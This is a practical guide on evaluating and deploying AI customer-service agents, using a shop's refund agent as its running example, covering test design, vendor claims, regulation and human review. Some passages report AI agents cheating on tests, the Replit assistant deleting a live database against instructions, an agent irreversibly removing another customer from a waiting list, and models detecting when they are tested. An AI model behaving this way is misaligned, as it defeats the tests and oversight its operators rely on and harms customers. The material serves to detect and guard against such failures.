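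The shop can't use these rates to predict how many refunds an agent will get wrong. The 25 scenarios aren't a sample of refund requests, and an agent that never cheats can still refund the wrong item by mistake. A low rate also doesn't imply that an agent is safe in other respects. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. The cheating rate is most useful as a warning about test results. If a vendor's agent runs on a model that cheats in half of such scenarios, the buyer should look closely at how the agent got its high score.

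A shop can plant shortcuts in its tests to see whether an agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a method for building shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The refund test could include a tool that marks a complaint as "resolved" without a payment. Any call to that tool while the customer is still owed $80 would count as a failure, and no judge would have to interpret it.

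### Two failures in use

In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that two of their tests would have given a warning. One rewords the task, which would have shown whether the assistant obeyed the ban on deletion in other circumstances. The other grades failures by severity, which would have exposed irreversible actions.

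They reached this view afterwards and didn't run the tests on Replit's assistant. Whether a test would have caught the fault depends on how often it occurred. If the assistant ignored the ban once in 1,000 tasks, a test with 100 tasks would have missed it about nine times in ten. If the deletion had happened on a test copy, comparing the records would certainly have revealed it. But for rare disasters, checking what the agent can do is a more dependable precaution. A tester who listed its tools would have found one that could delete live data, and could then have removed the permission or required a check before the tool ran.

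No reliable figure exists for how common such accidents are. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 622 of which involve destructive actions. The complaints are unverified, a language model sorted them into categories, and nobody knows how many uses of agents went without incident. They still suggest that a test should include a few requests where deleting or overwriting something is the easiest way to finish.

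New York City's chatbot for business owners gave advice that would have led them to break the law. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that asking the chatbot how confident it was would have revealed overconfidence, and that repeating a question would have produced conflicting answers. Either test might have helped, but repeating questions would not catch a chatbot that gives everyone the same illegal advice.

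The city could have tested the chatbot more directly by having its lawyers write correct answers to a few hundred questions that business owners really ask, then comparing the chatbot's answers with theirs. The refund shop can do the same with its policy. If the agent tells a customer on day 12 that the shop never refunds kettles, a clerk with the answer key will see the mistake, even if the agent gives the same answer in every run.

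## What evidence to demand from a vendor

A buyer usually sees a vendor's figures before running its own tests. The vendor chose the test requests behind those figures and decided what counted as correct. A buyer can learn much about those choices by sending the vendor questions before signing a contract. The table lists nine requests the refund shop could make, each with two invented replies, one of little use and one helpful.

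| Request | Inadequate reply | Adequate reply |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim | "It follows your policy every time" | "No refund call will break your limits on time, amount or payment method. The agent will hand over at most 4% of requests. In at least 98% of the others, it will make the decision your clerk would make" |
| The specification and who approved it | "The AI learns your rules" | A dated list of rules with decided cases, including day 30 and the day-45 kettle, signed by the shop's owner |
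| The assumptions behind any proof | "Mathematically verified" | "Delivery dates are accurate, and no other account can pay refunds. The check denies a call if data is missing" |
| The test cases and their source | "Thousands of real conversations" | "3,000 requests drawn at random from your autumn traffic, which our engineers hadn't seen" |
| Counts of all four outcomes | "98% accurate" | "Of 2,700 refunds due, the agent paid 2,610, refused 30 and handed over 60. Of 300 not due, it refused 270, paid 6 and handed over 24" |
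| The number of runs | "Extensively tested" | "Each request once, and 300 of them five times. Here are the results of every other test of this version" |
| The model version | "The latest model" | The dated version of the model, instructions, script and rules, identical to what the shop will get |
| Known failures | "None" | Transcripts of all 36 wrong decisions |
| Who paid for the test | "Independently validated" | "We paid an outside laboratory. It chose the cases and may publish any result" |

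AWS's claim of "up to 99%" accuracy, for which the company names no dataset or test, would leave most of the last column empty.

### What the replies reveal

A vendor who has to write out the exact claim must say, for each action, whether it guarantees that the agent will act correctly or states how often the agent does. The written claim may be much narrower than the one on the vendor's website.

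The specification shows whose interpretation of the rules the vendor used to test the agent. If the vendor's staff assumed the 30 days run from the order date, the agent can score 100% on their test and still turn away customers who are owed money.

The shop can check the assumptions behind a proof. For example, if the proof assumes that no other account can pay refunds, somebody should list every account with access to the payment service.

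The source of the test cases matters because the cases may not resemble the shop's requests, or the vendor may have kept revising the agent until it passed them.

Asking a vendor about every test run can uncover results it left out. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 75% chance of getting at least one perfect score in three tests of 100 different requests each, and the vendor could truthfully advertise that score.

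The version matters because a vendor may demonstrate its agent with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheaper one. The list of failures shows whether the agent fails on requests the shop often receives. The shop should also pick 50 transcripts that the vendor graded as correct and have its own clerk regrade them.

A test that the vendor paid for can still be sound if the tester chose the cases and could have published a bad result.

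A small shop can't expect a vendor to prepare all this for a single customer. But if the vendor has already run a proper test, sending the counts, the version and the source of the cases takes almost no extra work. The vendor may have good reason to withhold other customers' conversations, in which case it could offer to run the agent on the shop's own requests.

### Two agents that are both 98% accurate

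The four counts are the most important evidence to demand, because very different agents can have the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each make 60 mistakes in the 3,000 requests, so both are 98% accurate. One wrongly refuses 60 of the 2,700 customers who are owed a refund. The other pays 60 of the 300 who aren't, or one in five. In a month with 10,000 requests, the first agent would wrongly turn away 200 customers, and the second would pay 200 refunds by mistake. At $80 each, those refunds would cost $16,000.

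An agent that paid everybody would be 90% accurate on the same test, because nine in ten requests deserve a refund. A payment should count as correct only if the item, the amount and the account are all right. Otherwise, the refund for the working toaster would count as a success.

The vendor should count handovers to employees separately. If an agent passes on 600 of the 3,000 requests and gets 2,352 of the other 2,400 right, the vendor can again report 98%, even though the agent handled only 78% of all the requests correctly.

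### Workado's 98.3%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, has examined a claim of this kind in detail. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had trained it on research abstracts for an undergraduate thesis. Half the abstracts were written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was the students' result for academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, including text from AI models that the students hadn't used in training.

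The students had also tested their model on non-academic text and published the results online. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. A customer who learned where the 98.3% came from could have looked up both numbers.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it mixed up the two measures itself. It gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and one of its directors said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have recognised 95.8% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would get only half of them right. The advertised figure was still far too high for the tool's intended use, but someone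 worried about false accusations would need a different number from someone trying to catch AI-written essays.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, which the FTC issued in August 2025, contains no fine, though each later violation could cost up to $53,088. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence at the time. It also lists the records that Workado must keep:

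- the test protocols and the reasons for choosing the metrics
- the test data, its sources and the share of each type of case
- how the company processed the test data, and whether it did the same with the training data
- the steps it took to keep training and test data separate
- the reasons why the test data suit the expected use
- the statistical analyses, including confusion matrices (tables of the four counts)

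Another provision requires Workado to keep any tests or complaints that contradict its claims. A buyer can ask any vendor for the same records, which are especially useful because few vendors would volunteer them.

The order doesn't give Workado's customers access to these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said that Workado would have to post a statement of the evidence online, but the final order doesn't require this. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order was already adequate. A buyer who wants an outside test therefore has to negotiate for one.

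### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement by the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same figure as a percentage.

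In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces and said his investigation had found its metrics "likely inaccurate", wording that isn't in the agreement itself. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, insisted it had reported its rate accurately, and paid nothing. Texas didn't publish its own rate, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

Supporting such a claim takes about 300,000 cases without a severe error. If a clinician needs two minutes to check each summary, checking them all takes 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year. The advertised figure also needs a unit, since errors per 100,000 summaries and errors per 100,000 sentences are very different rates.

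The definition of "severe" matters just as much. If the refund agent's vendor counted only losses above $10,000 as severe, the agent might never make a severe error, because nothing in the shop costs that much. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) reports Pieces's defence that no industry-wide classification of hallucinations existed and that it had spent several years developing its own. The lack of a standard is a good reason for a company to write its own definition, but customers can't interpret its severe error rate until they have read that definition.

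Under the agreement with Texas, when Pieces advertises a metric, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell hospitals about known limitations and potentially harmful uses. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one if the company asks. *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) suggests that buyers turn the agreement's terms into questions for their own vendors.

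### The US rule on evidence for advertising claims

In the United States, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a rule the FTC explained in a 1984 policy statement. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show 98% accuracy", the company needs at least that proof. Vague praise such as "the smartest agent around" needs no proof, because nobody could test it.

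So if a vendor already promises 98% on its website, the evidence should exist. A vendor who answers the shop's request by offering to run a first test next month probably made the claim too early. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's.

The rule is of limited use to buyers because it requires a company to have evidence but not to show it to customers. Customers also can't sue under the FTC Act, although state laws may let them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) adds that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing.

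Of the companies in FTC cases, Air AI came closest to promising perfect reliability. It sold telephone agents, along with business coaching and licences to resell its software. Its marketing, quoted by the FTC (2025), described the AI as a worker that "never fails to deliver consistent performance". The FTC alleged that the agents often couldn't place calls, schedule appointments or take down an email address. One customer spent months building an agent to answer questions about house plans, but it hung up on people, read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, and made up answers.

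However, the case is weak precedent for accuracy claims. It mainly concerned promises about how much buyers would earn, and refund guarantees that Air AI allegedly seldom honoured. The company settled in March 2026, so no court decided what evidence a claim of consistent performance needs.

The FTC said it would still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", according to a press release quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. In December 2025, the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, but that case was about a tool that could write fake customer reviews, not about an accuracy figure. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the White House's instruction, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*,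 the agency concluded that the alleged facts didn't break the law and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers.

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It warns that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's output for ideological purposes without disclosing it, but it has little to do with error rates. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this warning with the agency's earlier focus on exaggerated claims about what AI can do. The proposal also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, citing Colorado's AI law as an example.

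Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the proposal attributes hallucinations to technical limits and doesn't treat them as deceptive in themselves. If the refund agent invents a rule, that alone wouldn't show that its vendor deceived the shop, but advertising an error rate that nobody had measured still could.

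The public comment period ended on 31 July. On 3 August the proposal was still pending, and *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urged the agency to withdraw it, arguing that the government shouldn't make itself "the arbiter of truth".

### What the EU requires vendors to declare

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the US rule by requiring some vendors to give customers accuracy figures. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use of a high-risk AI system must state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a minimum percentage, and it doesn't specifically require the four counts.

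An agent that only handles shop refunds probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits or assess whether people can repay a loan, so an agent doing that work would have to meet these requirements.

The Act originally set the starting date at 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A buyer who wants to rely on the declaration should ask a lawyer which date now applies to that type of system. The buyer can request the same information before that date.

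### Who pays when the agent is wrong

If an agent misinforms a customer, the company that uses it will often have to pay. Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

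The refund shop could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a customer asks whether the shop would take back a $250 coffee machine after 45 days, and the agent says yes. The customer buys it and asks for a refund on day 45. The tool-call check blocks the payment, as the rules require, but the customer bought the machine because of the agent's promise and may have a claim like Moffatt's.

Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a company's software form a binding contract even if no employee reviewed what it did. The shop therefore can't escape a deal just because no person agreed to it.

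Vendors may sometimes be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and it concerned employment law. A shop whose AI agent refunds the wrong item will usually have to rely on its contract to recover the loss from the vendor.

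### What a warranty covers

A warranty is a promise in a contract that a product will meet some standard, usually with a remedy if it doesn't. Software vendors often promise only that the product will work substantially as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, the customer may be entitled to a repair or a refund, but not to compensation for all the losses the fault caused. Many contracts also state that the vendor doesn't promise accurate AI output, and limit the vendor's total liability to a year's fees.

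Suppose the shop pays $2,000 a month for the agent that makes 200 mistaken payments. A liability cap of one year's fees, or $24,000, would cover only a month and a half of the shop's losses, and the contract might not cover wrong refunds at all.

Service credits are discounts on future bills that a vendor gives when its service misses a target. The targets usually cover availability and response time. A typical contract might reduce the month's bill by 10% if the agent is available less than 99.9% of the time. An agent that answers every request within a second but gets them all wrong would meet that target, so the shop would receive no credit.

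The shop can negotiate for better terms. The contract could define a wrong refund using the approved specification, name who settles disputed cases, and require the vendor to repay each mistaken payment. It could also require the vendor to cover claims by customers whom the agent misinformed (an indemnity).

Even a generous warranty only determines who bears a loss, so it isn't evidence that the agent is correct. The agent in the table's adequate reply made 6 mistaken payments in 3,000 requests. At that rate, it would make 20 a month, costing $1,600 at $80 each. A vendor who expects this can promise to repay every one, raise its monthly fee from $2,000 to $3,600 to cover the repayments, and keep its promise without reducing the number of mistakes.

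The same agent would also wrongly refuse about 100 customers a month. The shop would probably have no claim for these refusals, because it paid nothing out, and many of the customers would never complain. A warranty that pays only for proven losses would therefore not cover the agent's most common mistake.

A strong guarantee is some evidence that a vendor trusts its product if the vendor has enough money to pay refunds and a record of paying them. Air AI promised refunds, and according to the FTC's complaint, its sales staff stressed the guarantee when buyers worried about cost or performance. The FTC alleged that some customers lost as much as $250,000. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the defendants couldn't pay it, so the FTC agreed to accept $50,000 for all of the customers together.

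## Deciding whether to deploy and when to test again

A warranty determines who pays for mistakes, but the shop still has to decide which actions to let the agent take. By now the owner may have a proof about the tool-call check, error counts from 3,000 test requests and the vendor's replies. An assurance case is a written argument that connects evidence like this to a specific claim and states the assumptions and the remaining doubt.

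### An assurance case for the refund agent

Take the agent from the vendor's adequate replies. In a month of 10,000 requests, it would make 20 wrong payments and 100 wrong refusals, and hand 280 requests to employees. The owner's main claim could be:

From 1 January 2027, the tested version of the agent can decide refunds of up to $200 without an employee. No payment will break the limits on time, amount or payment method. At most 39 payments and 135 refusals a month will be wrong for other reasons.

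Each part of the claim needs its own support:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment breaks the three limits | A proof that the check enforces the approved rules, and a list of every account that can pay refunds | Delivery, approval and payment records are correct | Bugs in the code that fetches the records, or an account missing from the list |
| At most 39 other wrong payments a month | 6 in 3,000 random requests (upper limit 0.39%) | New requests resemble last autumn's, and the clerk graded correctly | Gift returns in January, and customers who lie |
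| At most 135 wrong refusals a month | 30 in the same 3,000 requests (upper limit about 1.35%) | The same | Customers who leave without complaining |

Each measured limit has 95% confidence, so the two together have only about 90%.

A proof and a test score cover different mistakes, so the owner can't average them into one number. But the owner can measure how often an assumption behind the proof fails. If 3,000 delivery dates all match the courier's own records, the share of wrong dates is probably below 0.1%. Even with a sound proof, the check could then apply the 30-day limit to a wrong date in up to 10 requests a month.

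The 3,000 test requests wouldn't reveal those cases, because the clerk graded them using the same delivery dates. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure, and its advice fits here too. The check also needs testing with forbidden calls. The enforcement layer in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) intervened on 94.8% of events that broke its policies, so it failed to intervene on about one in twenty.

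The case also has to explain why the evidence applies to this shop. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them "create the appearance of assurance". For example, a vendor could supply a valid proof for one version of its agent and an accurate test score for another. Good results at another shop aren't enough either. Under the method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), evidence from one deployment doesn't count towards another.

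The owner should write down the pass mark for each sub-claim before seeing any results. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for planning company agents, calls for this and for recording the test method, population, version and treatment of uncertainty. If the agent fails, the shop can redesign it, add controls, give it less to do or not deploy it.

The shop has no official template for this. Aviation and medical software have standards that require structured checks before use, but *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) found no equivalent for company agents in regulated industries. NIST launched a standards initiative for agents in February and plans to issue guidelines, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

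### Sorting the agent's actions

The main claim covers only refunds of up to $200, because the same evidence may justify one action and not another. The owner can sort actions by what a mistake costs and whether the shop can undo it:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund an order that the courier returned undelivered | About $80 | Seldom | Plain code, since the records contain every fact it needs |
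| Refund up to $200 after a complaint | About $80 | Seldom | Agent with a tool-call check |
| Refuse a refund | A lost customer | Yes, if somebody notices | Agent with a check or with human approval, depending on the error rate |
| Refund above $200, or make an exception for a loyal customer | Several hundred dollars | Seldom | Agent with human approval |
| Change a delivery date or a customer's payment details | Many wrong refunds | Only after tracing them all | No automation |

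IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes how a company called Dayos sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

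Reversibility should have its own column because an agent can do something permanent while completing a harmless task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and then couldn't put the customer back.

Official advice is stricter than this table. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also advises companies to consider other solutions first, including dropping tasks of little value. A refund agent moves money and reads customer records, so on a strict reading it doesn't qualify. The owner could argue that an $80 payment on the customer's own order is a small risk, but only if the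 agent has no wider access.

### What the mistakes and the reviews cost

The following costs are assumptions, and a real shop should replace them with its own:

- a wrong payment costs $80
- a wrong refusal costs $60 in lost custom and complaints
- an employee needs $5 worth of time to decide a request from scratch
- an employee needs $2 worth of time to review the agent's decision
- the agent costs $2,000 a month

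To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all 10,000 requests are small and that reviewers catch half of the agent's mistakes without adding any of their own. The agent pays 8,720 refunds a month, refuses 1,000 and hands over 280.

| Arrangement | Staff time | Mistakes | Total with the agent's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees decide everything | $50,000 | Their own, not yet measured | At least $50,000 (no fee) |
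| Agent decides, nobody reviews | $1,400 | $7,600 | $11,000 |
| Employees review every decision | $20,840 | $3,800 | $26,640 |
| Employees review refusals only | $3,400 | $4,600 | $10,000 |

Reviewing payments isn't worth the money here. It costs $17,440 a month and could save at most $1,600, because only 20 of the 8,720 payments are wrong. Reviewers find mistakes far more often among the refusals, where one in ten is wrong.

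In general, a review pays for itself when:

> share of decisions that are wrong × share of mistakes caught × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

If reviewers catch half of the mistakes, reviewing refusals is worthwhile when more than 6.7% of them are wrong, and the measured share is 10%. For payments the threshold is 5%, well above the measured 0.23%. Even at the upper limit of 39 wrong payments a month, the share would be only 0.45%, so more testing is unlikely to change the decision not to review payments. The decision to review refusals is less secure, because it would be wrong if a wrong refusal costs less than $40 or if reviewers catch fewer than a third of the mistakes.

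The agent would have to do much worse before the shop should go back to relying on employees alone. Even if employees never made a wrong decision, the agent would have to get about 7.6% of its decisions wrong, assuming its mix of mistakes stayed the same.

Large refunds need a separate calculation. Suppose they average $300, so that approval pays for itself once 1.3% of the agent's proposed payments are wrong. If the test included 150 such payments and all were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 2%. The shop would need about 225 correct cases before it could drop approval on grounds of cost. (The owner would also have to change the second rule.)

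These averages leave out the chance of a very large loss in one day. The agent pays about 290 refunds on a normal day, but a fault could make it pay everyone who asks, and more people might ask once they heard about it. If the payment service stops after 400 refunds in a day, the shop can lose at most about $32,000 before someone has to check what happened.

### "People make mistakes too"

Employees make mistakes too, so a vendor may fairly object if the shop demands perfection from the agent. If employees got 2% of requests wrong in the same proportions, their mistakes would add about $12,700 a month to the $50,000. But the vendor can't claim that its agent makes fewer mistakes than the employees until somebody has counted the mistakes of both.

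In a fair comparison, employees and the agent decide the same requests. A clerk who doesn't know who made each decision grades them all against one answer key and records how serious each mistake is. Few studies use a method close to this, and recent ones have reached conflicting results.

In *FrontierFinance* (2026), experts graded financial models built by people and by AI agents. People averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%. The graders would have rebuilt from scratch one model built by a person, two by GPT-5.4 and six by Opus 4.6. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), human experts also did better than a frontier model on a data analysis task, and their results varied less. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), people scored zero on 29% of the office tasks, while the AI agent with the fewest zeros did so on 38%.

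*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found the opposite when three people and an agent answered the same 30 questions about documents. Even when given the right pages, people took about four times as long as the average agent and were about 28% less accurate. None of these studies concerns refunds, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. They mainly show that whether people or agents do better depends on the task, so the shop has to measure its own employees.

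Even when an agent and a group of employees have the same error rate, their mistakes can be distributed differently. Suppose one of ten employees counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. If 200 customers a month fall between the two resulting deadlines, that employee wrongly refuses about 20 of them. An agent with the same misunderstanding refuses all 200. But correcting the agent's script fixes the mistake for every customer at once, while a manager may never find out which employee is making it.

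### Why human approval often fails

The shop's figures are based on the assumption that reviewers catch half of the agent's mistakes. That may be optimistic, because people who see one correct proposal after another tend to stop checking. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

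Anthropic's coding agent used to ask for permission before many actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and, partway through each session, saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

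Adding the testers to the classifier would hardly have helped. The testers caught 13.6% of commands overall, but they refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. That would have raised the total stopped to 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points. The gain was small because the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with its classifier. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing realistic work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), following wrong AI advice accounted for 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy. An experienced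 refund clerk will probably do better than a paid tester, but the shop shouldn't assume how much better.

What the reviewer sees also affects their decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from data the user had said not to share.

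| What reviewers saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but both are clearly better than the short description at stopping forbidden requests. The shop's review screen should therefore show the delivery date, the item and the customer's complaint from the records instead of the agent's summary.

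The middle column matters more in a shop than in the experiment, because nearly all of the agent's decisions in a shop are correct. If employees reviewed all 9,720 decisions at the error rates in the last row, they would catch 91 of the 120 mistakes and stop about 1,360 correct decisions. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake would probably stop fewer decisions, both correct and mistaken.

### Testing the reviewers with planted mistakes

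IMDA suggests treating rare overrides and very quick decisions as warning signs that reviewers are approving everything. Both are easy to record but hard to interpret. For example, a perfect reviewer of the shop's payments would overrule only 0.23% of them, and a reviewer who never reads them might overrule the same share.

Planting mistakes shows more clearly how well reviewers catch them. The software mixes wrong proposals into the review queue, using copies of old requests so that no customer is affected. The best mistakes to plant are ones the agent made in testing, since obvious blunders would make the reviewers look too good. Employees should know that the shop does this, but not which cases are planted.

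The shop could plant 30 mistaken refusals among 1,000 refusals a month without making mistakes noticeably more common. If employees catch 54 of the 90 planted over three months, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of about 51%. That would support the assumption that they catch half, which the owner can add to the assurance case as another sub-claim.

A clerk should also regrade some of the refusals that reviewers overturned. Reviewing refusals saves the shop only $1,000 a month, so 13 wrongly approved refunds at $80 each would use up the saving. If reviewers perform badly, shorter sessions may help, since Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated. The shop can also ask for approval less often. In *When Should Users Check?*, Weitekamp and MacLellan (2025) chose when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time spent checking against the time needed to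 repair a mistake. This cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end.

The software also needs an instruction for when no reviewer is available. IMDA recommends denying the action by default. For a refund above $200, that means the customer waits until the manager is back.

### From a silent trial to full use

First, the agent runs silently alongside the employees for a month, with its payment tool switched off. Employees decide each request without seeing the agent's proposal. The clerk then grades every case where the two differ and a random sample of those where they agree, since both may be wrong. This compares the agent with the shop's own staff, which the published studies can't do. The trial doesn't show how well the agent talks to customers, because the employees are asking the questions.

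Next, the agent handles 5% of requests, or 500 a month, which is few enough for the clerk to grade them all. These requests have to be chosen at random, because an agent that gets only the easy ones will look ready for the rest even if it isn't.

The owner should set the stopping limits before this stage begins, because a good month could make them reluctant to stop. One payment that breaks the limits on time, amount or payment method should stop the trial at once, because it disproves a guarantee. For other wrong payments, the shop could stop at four in 500 requests, since an agent as good as the test suggested would make about one. This rule would stop such an agent only about 2% of the time, but would stop one that wrongly pays 1% of requests about 73% of the time.

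If the agent stays within the limits, the shop can raise its share to 25% and then to 100%, with new limits for each stage. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to production. At 10,000 requests a month, the clerk can no longer grade everything. A random sample of 300 would contain about three wrong refusals at the rate found in testing and six if that rate doubled, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The employees who review all 1,000 refusals would notice a doubling sooner, because they would overturn roughly twice as many.

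Tests before deployment can't replace this monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. The NIST report, based on three workshops and 87 papers, sorts monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, security, compliance and effects on society. It calls best practice "nascent", so a vendor can't yet point to an established monitoring standard.

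### When the old evidence stops counting

The assurance case should list the events that would invalidate it. A change seldom voids everything, so the shop can limit retesting to the sub-claims that depended on what changed:

| Event | What it voids | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All measured error rates, but not the proof about the check | A new random sample, the difficult cases and repeated runs |
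| Changed instructions to the model | The same error rates | The same tests, starting with the cases the change was meant to fix |
| New tool | The claim that no refund can bypass the check | The list of routes to the payment service, the rules for the new tool, and requests that tempt the agent to misuse it |
| Revised refund policy | The specification, the proof and parts of the answer key | Decided cases for the owner to approve, the proof, and every test request with a new correct answer |
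| Different customers or products | The claim that the test resembles current requests | A new random sample, with enough cases from the new group |
| Change to the order database or payment service | The assumptions behind the proof | Date formats, missing data and lost payment replies |
| New reviewers or a new review screen | The reviewers' catch rate | Planted mistakes |

Small changes belong on the list too. For example, adding one sentence to make the refund agent friendlier could also make it more willing to grant exceptions. IMDA warns that in a complex system, a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it, and advises companies to define in advance what triggers a review.

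The easiest first test of a new model is to run it beside the old one on current requests without acting on its decisions. Suppose the two differ on 60 of 3,000 requests, and the clerk finds that the new model is right on 35 and the old one on 25. The new model is slightly better overall, but switching to it would give the wrong decision to 25 customers whom the old model handled correctly. If many of them were returning gifts, the shop could send gift returns to an employee until the vendor fixes the problem. The comparison doesn't reveal cases where both models make the same mistake, so the clerk still has to grade a random sample of the other 2,940 requests.

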